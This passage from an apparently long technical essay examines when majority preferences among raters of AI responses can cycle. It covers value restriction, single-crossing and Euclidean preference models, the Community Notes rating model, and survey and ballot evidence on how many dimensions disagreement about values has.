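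A large domain may not describe any plausible group of raters. In the 224-ranking domain, only four of the eight responses can come first, and only four can come last. The single-peaked domain has fewer rankings, but it allows any response to be someone's favourite. Some Condorcet domains contain only four rankings, yet adding any other ranking would make a majority cycle possible.

### Checking the triples

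A set of m responses contains m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 triples. Ten responses give 120 triples, 100 give 161,700, and 1,000 give 166,167,000. The guarantee requires every triple to be value-restricted. If one triple in a million failed, a set of 1,000 responses would still contain about 166 failures.

A computer that already had every rater's full ranking could easily check every triple. Collecting those rankings is hard, because a rater who sorts 1,000 responses by comparing two at a time needs about 8,500 comparisons even with an efficient method. Showing that value restriction fails is much easier, since three raters who rank a single triple ABC, BCA and CAB are enough.

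Adding raters can only make the condition harder to meet, because each new rater may supply a missing ranking. If raters ranked three responses at random, each of the nine versions of value restriction would hold with probability (2/3)ⁿ, where n is the number of raters. The triple would be value-restricted with probability at most 9 × (2/3)ⁿ, which is less than 1 in 2,500 for 25 raters.

### Restrictions that leave Arrow's theorem standing

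Arrow's theorem can still apply when a large share of the rankings is excluded. Suppose raters compare three sensible answers and one garbled text, and everyone ranks the garbled text last. Only six of the 24 strict rankings can then occur, fewer than the nine that Fishburn's scheme allows. But those six include every order of the three sensible answers, so Arrow's theorem applies to those answers. Any procedure that satisfies social ordering, weak Pareto and independence must let one rater decide the order of the three.

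*Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) defines a free triple as three alternatives that people may rank in any order. The survey builds on a 1979 theorem by Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows how one person's power over one free triple can extend to another. Suppose raters may rank A, B and C in any order, and B, C and D in any order. By Arrow's theorem, each triple has a rater who dictates its order. Both triples contain B and C, and two different raters cannot both dictate the order of that pair because they might disagree, so the same rater must dictate the order of both triples.

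The argument can continue along a chain of free triples in which each triple shares two responses with the next. Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite proved that there is a single dictator whenever all raters may choose from the same list of rankings and such chains connect all the pairs on which raters can disagree. Weak Pareto determines the group's ranking of any pair on which all raters must have the same strict preference. If two free triples share only one response, the argument cannot carry over from one to the other, and different raters may dictate them.

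Many restrictions that economists find natural leave such chains in place. Economists often assume, for example, that people choose among bundles of public goods, always want more of each good, and have smooth preferences that favour balance between them. Le Breton and Weymark report that some version of Arrow's conclusion typically holds in such settings. The exception is alternatives on one dimension with single-peaked preferences, where no triple is free. Their survey finds more mixed results for procedures that only have to choose the best of the available alternatives without ranking them all.

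Raters can also agree on what makes a response good and still have free triples. Suppose each response has an accuracy score and a friendliness score, and every rater wants more of both.

| Response | Accuracy | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 3 |
| Y | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Z | 3 | 1 |

A rater who cares mostly about friendliness ranks the three responses XYZ, and one who cares mostly about accuracy ranks them ZYX. A rater who adds the two scores puts Y last, and one who judges a response by its weaker score puts Y first. For these last two raters, a slight leaning towards accuracy or friendliness decides the order of X and Z. All six orders are therefore possible even if no rater wants less accuracy or less friendliness. Value restriction would exclude at least two of these orders, but the raters' shared standards exclude none.

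### A guarantee or a favourable distribution

Value restriction guarantees that the majority preference is transitive, however the raters are distributed over the permitted rankings. When the condition fails, a cycle is possible but may still be unlikely. If a few dozen or more raters rank three responses at random, their rankings almost never satisfy value restriction, but the majority preference cycles less than 9 per cent of the time, even in very large groups.

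Suppose three of five raters rank the responses ABC, one ranks them BCA and one ranks them CAB. All the rankings in group 1 occur, so value restriction fails. But A beats B by four to one, B beats C by four to one, and A beats C by three to two, so the majority ranking is ABC. With these three rankings, the result depends on how many raters hold each one. If one of the ABC raters switches to BCA, C beats A by three to two and the majority cycles.

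Niemi (1969) studied groups in which only some people have single-peaked rankings, a condition he called partial single-peakedness, in *Majority Decision-Making with Partial Unidimensionality*. *Partial Single-Peakedness* attributes his simulation results to the fact that small departures from completely random rankings virtually guarantee a transitive majority.

A small departure can have this effect. Suppose nine tenths of the raters choose among all six rankings at random, and the remaining tenth divide evenly among the four that are single-peaked on the line A, B, C. Three quarters of that tenth prefer B to A, and three quarters prefer B to C. Overall, B would therefore get about 52.5 per cent of the votes against either rival on average. With 11 raters, chance often overturns such a lead, but with 10,001 it does so less than once in a million times. B then beats both A and C, so there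 is no cycle.

Some departures from randomness don't help, however. If the same tenth of the raters were instead divided evenly among ABC, BCA and CAB, the expected share of the votes for each majority in the cycle would be about 51.7 per cent. Increasing the total number of raters would then make the cycle more likely.

A different kind of condition depends on how opposite rankings cancel. A rater who ranks the responses ABC and one who ranks them CBA disagree about every pair, so removing both leaves every majority margin unchanged. The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and his co-authors call a distribution net value-restricted if the rankings left after all such cancellations satisfy value restriction on every triple. All six rankings occur in the following group of nine raters, so ordinary value restriction fails.

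| Ranking | Raters | Opposite ranking | Raters | Left after cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 2 | CBA | 1 | one ABC |
| ACB | 2 | BCA | 1 | one ACB |
| BAC | 2 | CAB | 1 | one BAC |

None of the three remaining raters puts A last, so value restriction holds among them and their majority cannot cycle. The full group has the same majorities as these three. A beats B and B beats C, each by five to four, and A beats C by six to three.

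Cancellation also gives an exact test for cycles. At most one ranking from each opposite pair can remain, and opposite rankings always belong to different groups, so a cycle requires all three rankings in group 1 or all three in group 2 to remain. Elsholtz and List, adapting a result by Nicholas Miller, prove that there is then a cycle exactly when each of the three rankings is held by fewer than half of the remaining raters. In the five-rater example nothing cancels, but three of the five raters hold ABC, so the majority is transitive.

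Developers who know how many raters hold each ranking can count the majorities directly, so they do not need any of these conditions. The conditions are more useful for explaining why cycles are absent, or for predicting their absence on new prompts if raters' rankings follow a stable pattern. Such predictions are less reliable than those from value restriction, which still holds after any rater is removed, whereas cancellation may not, because the removed rater may have been cancelling out another. If the developers drew three of the nine raters above at random, there would be a majority cycle in 6 of the 84 possible samples, or about 7 per cent.

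## One line of ideology, and what a second line does

Single-peakedness and value restriction both limit where raters can rank particular responses. The single-crossing condition instead orders the raters along a line, for example from political left to right. It does not require the responses to have an order of their own, so it is the most promising condition for avoiding majority cycles over free-form text.

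### Putting the raters in order

A profile is single-crossing if we can line up the raters so that, for any two responses, preference switches at most once along the line. The switch can come at a different place for each pair. Economists use the condition in models of income tax. As Elkind and colleagues explain, if a voter prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, voters with lower incomes should prefer it too, for instance because they gain more from redistribution.

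Suppose a user asks whether rent control works, and the model can give a left-leaning answer (L), a right-leaning answer (R) or a badly written neutral one (N). Five raters, ordered politically from left to right, rank the answers as follows.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | L | L | R | R | R |
| Middle | N | R | L | N | N |
| Worst | R | N | N | L | L |

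The preference between N and R switches after rater 1, between L and R after rater 2, and between L and N after rater 3. Each answer is some rater's last choice, so no ordering of the answers makes these preferences single-peaked. The majority still ranks the answers R, then L, then N. It prefers R to L and L to N by three to two each, and R to N by four to one.

The majority's ranking, R, L, N, is also rater 3's. In a single-crossing profile with an odd number of raters, the majority always agrees with the rater in the middle of the line. Elkind and colleagues credit this result, the representative voter theorem, to Paul Rothstein (1991). Suppose the middle rater prefers x to y. Preference between x and y switches at most once along the line, so either everyone to the left of the middle rater or everyone to the right also prefers x. Together with the middle rater, they form a majority. This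 holds for every pair, so the majority relation is the middle rater's ranking and cannot cycle. Single-peaked preferences do not guarantee that any rater's ranking matches the majority's.

With an even number of raters, two are in the middle. A strict majority prefers x to y exactly when both of them do, so there can be ties but no strict cycles.

Single-crossing profiles contain few different rankings. As we move along the line, the ranking changes only when some pair of responses switches, and each pair can switch only once. Since m responses form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, a profile can contain at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rankings. For ten responses, that is 46, compared with 512 single-peaked rankings. A simple model of disagreement explains why raters' preferences should switch in such an orderly way, which would otherwise be implausible.

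### Shared quality plus one line of disagreement

Suppose rater i's reward for a response x is

rᵢ(x) = u(x) + tᵢ v(x)

Here u(x) is a quality that every rater values equally, v(x) is the response's ideological slant, and tᵢ is rater i's position on a line. A rater likes a positive slant if tᵢ is positive and dislikes it if tᵢ is negative, and feels more strongly the further tᵢ is from zero.

Rater i prefers x to y if the following difference is positive:

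[u(x) − u(y)] + tᵢ [v(x) − v(y)]

As t increases, this difference steadily rises, steadily falls or stays the same, so it changes sign at most once. If the slants differ, it changes sign at t = −[u(x) − u(y)] / [v(x) − v(y)]. Ordering the raters by t therefore gives a single-crossing profile, and the majority follows the rater with the median t. The scores u(x) + t v(x), with t set to the median, capture the majority's preferences in the sense of Liu and colleagues.

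The rent-control rankings fit this model. Let L have quality 1 and slant −1, R have quality 1 and slant 1, and N have quality 0 and slant 0. Raters at −2, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 then have the rankings in the table. The median rater, at 0.5, gives R a reward of 1.5, L a reward of 0.5 and N a reward of 0.

The argument requires only that the disagreement between raters be simple, and it places no limit on how varied the responses are. The functions u and v can depend on anything in a text, including its length, tone, accuracy and choice of examples. There can be a million responses, and raters can have valleys on every ordering of them that a researcher might try. The disagreement has to be simple only within each prompt, because cycles involve responses to the same prompt. Raters could line up in one order on rent control and in a quite different order on medical advice.

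The model also covers raters who trade off two qualities that everyone wants. Let a(x) be a response's accuracy and f(x) its friendliness, and suppose rater i gives accuracy a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and friendliness a weight 1 − wᵢ. The reward is then f(x) + wᵢ [a(x) − f(x)], which is shared quality plus one line. The responses X, Y and Z in the previous section, which differed in accuracy and friendliness, allowed all six rankings. Weighted averages allow only four of them: XYZ, XZY, ZXY and ZYX. No choice of weights puts Y first, although judging responses by their weaker score did.

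Another special case is the 1-Euclidean profile, in which raters and responses can be placed at points on a line so that each rater prefers the nearer of any two responses. A rater at t then ranks each response, at its point x, by −(x − t)², which equals −x² + 2tx − t². The last term is the same for every response, so it does not affect the ranking. The rest consists of a quality, −x², that is the same for all raters, and a slant, 2x, multiplied by t. 1-Euclidean profiles are therefore single-crossing, and they are also single-peaked. Not every profile with both properties is 1-Euclidean, and Elkind and colleagues give a counterexample with three raters and six responses.

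### The Community Notes model

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), uses a model of this form. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original version, named after the system's pilot. It predicts how helpful rater u will find note n as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ fₙ

The first two terms, a constant and the rater's generosity, do not affect which of two notes a rater prefers. The preference depends only on the note's own helpfulness, iₙ, plus the product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints. The model estimates all the viewpoints from the ratings alone, without left or right labels, by minimising squared error with a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times heavier on μ, iᵤ and iₙ than on the viewpoints, so the model explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's general helpfulness.

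If raters' preferences matched these predictions, no majority could cycle over the notes on a post. But Community Notes does not follow the majority. The original design showed a note to the public if its iₙ was at least 0.40. Ranking notes by iₙ gives the order that a hypothetical rater at zero would prefer, whereas the majority's order is that of the median rater. Suppose the median rater is at 0.6. Leaving out the constants, that rater's predicted rating is 0.5 for a note with helpfulness 0.5 and viewpoint 0, and 0.6 for a note with helpfulness 0.3 and viewpoint 0.5. The majority prefers the second note, but only the first reaches the 0.40 threshold.

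Wojcik and colleagues compared their method with a rule that selected a note if at least 84 per cent of its ratings were favourable. In a survey, Twitter users rated the notes chosen by their method as more helpful than those chosen by the baselines, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. We would expect a larger gain among Republicans if the pilot's contributors leaned left, since counting votes gives more weight to the side with more raters.

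The model also gives every rater the same influence once it has accounted for ideology. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) changes this by adding a quality parameter for each rater. Raters could differ in how much they care about quality without causing cycles. If rater i's reward is aᵢ u(x) + tᵢ v(x) and every aᵢ is positive, dividing by aᵢ leaves every ranking unchanged and gives the original model with tᵢ/aᵢ in place of tᵢ. If some raters dislike what others regard as quality, the division reverses their rankings and the guarantee against cycles no longer holds.

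### When raters answer inconsistently

The derivation assumes that each rater has a fixed ranking, but real raters may answer differently when they compare the same responses twice. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own reward, u(x) + tᵢ v(x), and a response wins a comparison if it gets more than half of all answers.

If the raters' positions are spread symmetrically around a centre, noise in their answers does not cause majority cycles. We can pair each rater above the centre with one equally far below it. If someone at the centre would prefer x to y, the two raters together choose x more than half of the time, because if one leans towards y, the other leans more strongly towards x. The majority of answers therefore matches the preference at the centre for every two responses, and so cannot cycle. This argument works for any noise that depends only on the gap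 in reward and treats the two responses alike.

Noise can create a cycle when the distribution is asymmetric. Suppose 60 per cent of raters are at t = 0 and care only about quality, while 40 per cent are at t = 1 and also care about slant.

| Response | Quality | Slant | Reward at t = 0 | Reward at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The larger group ranks the responses C, B, A, and the smaller group ranks them A, B, C. If everyone always reported their true preference, the larger group's ranking would win every pair by 60 to 40. The results change with the amount of noise, which we can vary by multiplying all the rewards by the same number.

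| Rewards | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as large (little noise) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | C, B, A |
| As in the table above | 54.2% | 54.2% | 47.1% | Cycle |
| One tenth as large (heavy noise) | 51.5% | 51.5% | 52.8% | A, B, C |

In the middle row, the larger group sees a gap of only one point between A and B, so its members contradict their ranking 27 per cent of the time. The smaller group sees a gap of three points and contradicts its ranking 5 per cent of the time. This consistency outweighs its smaller numbers, so A beats B. B beats C for the same reason. The gap between A and C is twice as large for both groups, so the larger group contradicts its ranking only 12 per cent of the time, and C beats A.

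With very little noise, the answers follow the median rater. With heavy noise, the share of answers for each response depends almost entirely on the average reward gap, so the answers follow an imaginary rater at the average position, which is 0.4 here. The two extremes give opposite rankings, and in this example the answers cycle when the rewards are between about 0.8 and 1.6 times those listed. A cycle in comparison data therefore does not prove that raters disagree along more than one line. Developers could avoid such cycles by asking each rater about each pair several times and counting only that rater's more frequent answer, though this would multiply the cost.

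### Adding a second line

Suppose instead that raters disagree about two things, such as left–right politics and trust in official institutions. Each rater now has a position on both lines, and each response has a slant on both. The reward is the response's quality plus the dot product of the rater's positions and the response's slants, which we get by multiplying position by slant on each line and adding the two results.

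In this example, three responses of equal quality are at A (2, −1), B (1, −2) and C (0, 0), and three raters are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Each rater's rewards for the three responses, without the shared quality, are as follows.

| Rater | Position | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | −2 | 0 | C, A, B |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | B, C, A |

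Raters 1 and 2 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 3 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each rater's preferences are regular and fully described by two numbers, but the majority preference still cycles, just as in the headache example.

The cycle does not depend on these exact numbers. Neighbouring responses in each rater's ranking are one point apart, so the cycle remains if the responses differ in quality by less than one point. A larger difference can end it. If C's quality were 1.5 points higher than the others', C would beat both A and B. Such cycles can therefore arise among responses of similar quality, but a clearly better response can still win.

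This can happen even when raters don't have opposing ideologies. *Aggregation* gives the example of an AI system that has to be helpful, harmless and honest. Suppose every rater wants more of all three, and the responses score as follows.

| Response | Helpful | Harmless | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A rater who cares mostly about helpfulness ranks them A, C, B. One who cares mostly about harmlessness ranks them B, A, C, and one who cares mostly about honesty ranks them C, B, A. The majority prefers A to C, C to B and B to A. This cycle is possible because, with three criteria, each rater has two weights that can vary separately, instead of the single weight needed for two criteria.

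A weak second line can still cause cycles, but it cannot make the majority reverse a clear preference of the median rater on the first line. Suppose the second line never changes any rater's comparison of two responses by more than some small amount e, and that the median rater, ignoring the second line, prefers x to y by more than e. The gap between x and y changes steadily along the first line, so everyone on one side of the median rater prefers x by at least as much. The second line cannot reverse any of these preferences, so a majority still prefers x. Every cycle must therefore include a pair that the median rater finds almost equally good when we ignore the second line.

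Community Notes provides some evidence about how strong a second line can be. Wojcik and colleagues used a single line because adding a second reduced the error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073, and their data were sparse, with 124,241 ratings from 3,261 raters. They expected to add lines as the number of contributors grew. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) report in *Two Fault Lines* that the platform's scoring models still represent each viewpoint with one number. They tested whether one was enough by fitting versions with up to three lines to 55.7 million ratings.

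| Lines in the model | Error on unseen ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.289 |

The second line reduced the error by a further 6 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement from the first, and the third added almost nothing. To check that the second line did not just reflect which topics people rate, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions without any notes on Covid or Ukraine. They then used these positions to predict ratings on those two topics, and the second line improved the predictions even more than the first.

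They interpret the first line as left–right politics and the second as trust in institutions, but they measured neither directly. They acknowledge that part of the second line may reflect region or language. They study which notes the platform publishes, so their results don't show how often majorities cycle. But if two lines describe these raters better than one, the model no longer guarantees that majorities are transitive.

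The responses to a particular prompt may still differ along only one line. If their slants all lie on a straight line in the two-dimensional space, only each rater's position in that direction affects how they rank the responses, and the model reduces to quality plus one line. Some topics on Community Notes come closer to this than others. Andreou and Sirivianos find that notes on immigration, elections and guns spread mainly along the first line, while notes on Ukraine and on Israel and Gaza spread about equally along both. However, in all ten topics the spread on the second line is at least half that on the first. Some of the spread on the second line is probably noise, since fitting a model with two lines gives a large spread on both even when the ratings are randomly shuffled.

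### Majority rule in a plane

Political scientists have studied the same problem in a spatial form. A profile is d-Euclidean if we can place raters and responses in d-dimensional space so that each rater prefers the nearer of any two responses. As on a line, ranking by distance is equivalent to ranking by a shared quality plus a dot product, so d-Euclidean preferences are a special case of quality plus d lines.

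In two dimensions, majority rule usually has no stable outcome if any point in the plane can be a response. Suppose three raters are at the corners of a triangle. If the current response is not on the side between raters 1 and 2, moving it to the nearest point on that side brings it closer to both of them, so they both prefer the new response. The same is true of the other two sides. No point lies on all three sides, so whatever the current response is, a majority prefers some other one.

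In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out the special conditions that an undefeated response requires. For an odd number of raters with distance-based preferences and different favourite points, a response is undefeated only if it is one rater's favourite and all the other raters can be paired so that the two in each pair lie in exactly opposite directions from it. This is because if more than half of all the raters lie on one side of a line through the response, a small move towards that side wins a majority. With one rater at the response itself, any line through it that misses the other raters must therefore split them evenly. For the split to stay even as the line turns, whenever the line passes a rater in one direction from the response, it must also pass one in the opposite direction. A small shift in one rater's views is usually enough to break this symmetry.

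On a line, by contrast, the median rater's favourite never loses a pairwise majority vote, because raters to the left and right of the median lie in opposite directions from it, and their distance from it doesn't matter.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when no response is undefeated, majority rule can lead from any point to any other through a sequence of responses in which each beats the one before. Suppose the three raters stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and we start with a response at its centre. If we reflect the response across one side, the two raters at the ends of that side are exactly as far from the new point as from the old one, so if we then nudge the new point slightly towards the side, both prefer it. We do the same with the second side and the third, and then go round again. After six votes, each won by two to one, the response is about three side lengths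 from where it started, and all three raters like it much less than the response at the centre.

A person who controlled the order of the votes could use such a sequence to reach almost any result. But the theorem does not guarantee that a particular set of sampled responses contains a cycle. Plott's and McKelvey's results also assume that every point in the space is a possible response, and a language model may not be able to write a text for every point.

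### What "low-dimensional" rules out

A d-Euclidean model with a small d excludes most profiles but still allows cycles. Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022), in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, show that when there are many more raters and responses than dimensions, almost no random profile fits the model exactly. They also discuss a theorem by Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier about circular profiles, in which k raters rank k responses and each rater's ranking is the previous rater's with the first response moved to the end. A d-Euclidean model rules out such a profile whenever d is at most k − 2. The headache profile has k = 3, so only a one-dimensional model rules it out. A two-dimensional model rules out the circular profile of four responses but still allows cycles of three.

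Extra dimensions weaken single-peakedness even more. To define it for d dimensions, we order the same responses along d different lines. A response lies between two others only if it does so on every line, and raters may not rank such a response below both of the others. If we order four responses A, B, C, D on one line and B, A, D, C on a second, no response lies between two others on both lines, so every ranking is allowed. Every profile of four responses is therefore two-dimensional single-peaked, including those with cycles.

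Elkind and colleagues prove that every profile with up to 2^(2^(d−1)) responses is d-dimensional single-peaked, and that this limit is exact. The limit is 4 responses for two dimensions, 16 for three, 256 for four and 65,536 for five. A developer who compared 16 responses to a prompt could therefore describe any preferences as single-peaked in three dimensions. A good fit in two dimensions is weak evidence of order too. In several sets of real election data, Sui and colleagues (2013) found pairs of lines on which between 47 and 65 per cent of voters had single-peaked preferences. Elkind and colleagues suggest that the weakness of the two-dimensional condition may partly explain this result.

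The claim that people's values are low-dimensional rules out majority cycles only if it means that raters disagree along one dimension, though the responses can differ along many more. Suppose raters and responses are points in a space with a thousand dimensions, each rater prefers nearer responses, and all the raters lie on one straight line. The points equally far from any two responses form a flat boundary, which a straight line crosses at most once unless it lies within the boundary. Preference between the two responses therefore switches at most once along the line of raters, so the majority agrees with the rater in the middle, whose preferences cannot cycle. If three raters instead form a triangle, majority preferences can cycle even in two dimensions.

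## How many dimensions disagreement about values has

Majority preferences cannot cycle if raters disagree along a single dimension, but they can if raters disagree along two. Researchers have looked for such dimensions in legislators' votes, opinion surveys and questionnaires about values. Legislators' votes come close to fitting a single dimension, but the general public's views do not, and the rankings on real ballots fit one very badly. Elections still almost never produce a majority cycle, and the restrictions described so far usually do not explain why.

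### What a fitted dimension measures

Most counts of dimensions come from factor analysis or a close relative of it. Suppose a survey asks many people ten questions, and a researcher rescales the answers to each question so that they have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The simplest factor model describes person i's answer to question j as

aᵢⱼ = λⱼ tᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here tᵢ is the person's position on a hidden line, also with variance 1. The number λⱼ measures how strongly the answer to question j depends on that position, and eᵢⱼ is the part of the answer that the position doesn't explain. If eᵢⱼ is uncorrelated with tᵢ, the line accounts for a share λⱼ² of the variation in answers to question j. The variance explained is the average of these shares over the ten questions. Models with more factors add more lines in the same way.

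One dimension can explain far more of the variance than any other and still leave most of it unexplained. Suppose the answers to every two of the ten questions have a correlation of 0.2. In principal component analysis, a method closely related to factor analysis, the first component then explains (1 + 9 × 0.2)/10, or 28 per cent, of the variance, and each of the other nine explains 8 per cent. A researcher might call the data one-dimensional because the first component is three and a half times as large as any other, although it leaves 72 per cent of the variance unexplained. If the questions were completely unrelated, each component would explain 10 per cent.

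Raters' preferences may not be single-crossing even when one line explains nearly all the variation in their scores. Suppose a line explains 99 per cent of the variation across a large set of responses, and three of the responses are equally good and sit at the same point on it. The line predicts that each rater likes all three equally, so the remaining 1 per cent determines how each rater ranks them. Those rankings could be the headache profile, because variance explained is an average over all the responses and a cycle needs only three.

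Factor analysis can also find too many dimensions. In a 1-Euclidean profile, all raters and responses lie on one line, and a rater at t scores a response at x as −x² + 2tx − t². The first term disappears when the researcher subtracts each response's average score. The other two terms depend on the rater through t and t², which behave like two factors, although the t² term doesn't affect how anyone ranks the responses.

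### Legislators and the public

The strongest evidence for a single dimension comes from the US Congress. In work that began in the 1980s, the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal represented legislators and the two possible outcomes of each recorded vote as points in a space, placed so that legislators would tend to vote for the nearer outcome. For votes from 1789 to 1985, a one-dimensional model classified roughly 83 per cent of individual choices correctly, and a two-dimensional model about 85 per cent. Guessing that every legislator votes with the majority is right about two thirds of the time, so the first dimension removes about half of the errors. The second dimension mattered mostly when slavery or civil rights split the parties internally.

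If one line classified every vote correctly, preferences between any two outcomes would switch at most once along it, as single-crossing requires. Congress comes fairly close, but legislators are unusual raters because party leaders put pressure on them and decide which proposals reach the floor. Congress also rarely votes on all three pairs among three proposals, so a majority cycle could exist without appearing in the voting record.

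In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared candidates for Congress with a sample of the public. The average association between positions on different domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Many members of the public also changed their answers when interviewers repeated the questions two years later. Some of this instability comes from the questions. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder showed that people's positions look much more stable if researchers average their answers to many questions on a topic.

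Public opinion still has more than one dimension when it is measured better. Studies often separate economic attitudes, such as those to taxes and welfare, from cultural ones, such as those to abortion and immigration. In a 2019 study of surveys from 99 nations, Ariel Malka, Yphtach Lelkes and Christopher Soto found that culturally right-wing attitudes went with economically left-wing ones more often than with economically right-wing ones. A single left–right line therefore describes many publics poorly, even if it describes their politicians well.

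In 2018, Benjamin Lauderdale, Chris Hanretty and Nick Vivyan split the variation in Americans' opinions into three parts. They used surveys that asked the same people about the same issues more than once. Answers that follow from a person's general ideology should be predictable from their answers to other questions. Idiosyncratic answers are not predictable in this way, but the person repeats them later. Unstable answers are ones the person does not repeat.

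| Source of variation | Average share across high-profile US issues |
|---|---|
| One ideological line | about 1/7 |
| Idiosyncratic but stable views | about 3/7 |
| Unstable answers | about 3/7 |

Allowing a second dimension doubled the share of the variation due to ideology. A single dimension also accounted for almost twice as much of the variation among people who knew a lot about politics as among people who knew little.

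These figures describe how opinions on different issues fit together, whereas a cycle involves responses to a single prompt, so they don't rule out raters disagreeing along one line on each prompt. If the responses to a question about the minimum wage differ only in how strongly they favour a rise, each rater's view of the minimum wage puts them somewhere on the line from weakest to strongest support, whatever they think about abortion. The majority preference can therefore be transitive even if raters' opinions on one issue are unrelated to their opinions on others.

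The weak links between issues matter when a response takes a position on several of them. If a user asks for a complete party manifesto, each response combines views on tax, immigration, policing and other issues. A single line can describe raters' disagreement only if their positions on these issues are strongly correlated, and among the public they mostly aren't. Unstable answers are a problem whether a response covers one issue or several, because noise can create majority cycles even among raters whose views fit on one line.

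### Questionnaires about values

The best-known map of values across countries, which Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel popularised using the World Values Survey, has two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put more weight on tolerance and participation. In Inglehart and Wayne Baker's 2000 version, the two axes explained about 70 per cent of the variation between the averages of 65 societies on ten questions, but only about 40 per cent of the variation among individuals.

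The figures differ because averaging over a country removes most of the variation between individuals. A company that recruits raters deals with individuals, so the lower figure is more relevant. Researchers also chose the questions behind both axes because they captured the two themes well, and a different set of questions could produce a different number of axes.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He found that they form a circle in this order, with universalism next to self-direction, and conformity and tradition sharing a segment. People who prioritise one value tend to care about its neighbours too, and less about the values opposite it. A circle needs two dimensions, which Schwartz describes as openness to change against conservation,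 and concern for others against self-interest.

A circle of values is enough to produce a majority cycle. Suppose a user asks whether to accept a job abroad. One response emphasizes the adventure (stimulation), another the influence the job would bring (power), and a third the family left behind (benevolence). Of three raters, one puts self-direction first, one achievement and one tradition. If the circle's nine segments are equally wide and each rater prefers responses whose values are closer to their own around the circle, the raters rank the responses as follows.

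| | Self-direction | Achievement | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Adventure | Influence | Family |
| Middle | Family | Adventure | Influence |
| Worst | Influence | Family | Adventure |

The majority prefers adventure to family, family to influence, and influence to adventure. Schwartz does not claim that people judge texts by distance around the circle, so this cycle is possible but his theory does not predict it. Three ordinary raters whose priorities lie a third of the circle apart could produce it.

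Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed, uses a different list, originally of five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In 2011 Jesse Graham and colleagues analysed 34,476 people's answers to an online questionnaire and found that a model with five factors fitted the answers better than models with fewer. A revised questionnaire from 2023 splits fairness into equality and proportionality, making six foundations.

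Neither list establishes how many dimensions raters disagree along. People can care about ten different values and still disagree along one dimension, if a difference in the weight they put on one value always comes with proportional differences in the weights they put on the other nine. Political position partly aligns people's weights in this way. Americans on the left tend to stress care and fairness, while those on the right spread their concern more evenly over all five foundations. If political position completely determined a person's weights, the five foundations would produce only one dimension of disagreement. The better fit of the five-factor model is evidence that political position does not completely determine them.

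### Testing rankings on real ballots

Ballots that rank all the candidates allow a more direct test, since the restrictions concern rankings. In *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013) used ballots from two constituencies in Ireland's 2002 general election. For each constituency, they searched for the order of candidates that made the largest number of complete rankings single-peaked.

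| | Dublin West | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 9 | 12 |
| Complete rankings | 3,800 | 3,662 |
| Single-peaked on the best line | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Expected on a fixed line if rankings were random | 0.07% | 0.0004% |
| Single-peaked on the best pair of lines found | 65.7% | 47.3% |
| The same, ignoring up to two candidates per voter | 99.7% | 93.8% |

The complete rankings fit a line far more often than random ones would, even allowing for the researchers having picked the best line afterwards. But more than 97 per cent of these rankings in one constituency and more than 99 per cent in the other do not fit. Few voters ranked every candidate, and those who did may have cared little about the order near the bottom. When Sui and colleagues included incomplete ballots, still only 6 or 6.5 per cent fitted, even though unranked candidates cannot make a ballot violate single-peakedness.

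Their results also rule out single-crossing. They found the best line, removed the voters who fitted it, and repeated this with the rest. This took 447 lines for Dublin West, which had nine candidates, and 1,452 for Dublin North, which had twelve. Each new line fits at least one ranking that no earlier line did, so the ballots contain at least that many different rankings. A single-crossing profile can contain at most 37 different rankings of nine candidates, or 67 of twelve.

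Two lines fit voters' rankings much better than one, but two-dimensional single-peakedness is a weak condition. Sui and colleagues give an example with five candidates in which it restricts how voters can rank only one set of three. They acknowledge that the better fit comes with weaker predictions.

Two-dimensional Euclidean preferences are a stricter test, because they require a single map of voters and candidates on which each voter prefers the nearer of any two candidates. Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues tested 7,743 sets of complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, in *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (2026). They proved that 7,300 of the sets (94 per cent) fit no such map and that 383 do, leaving 60 undecided.

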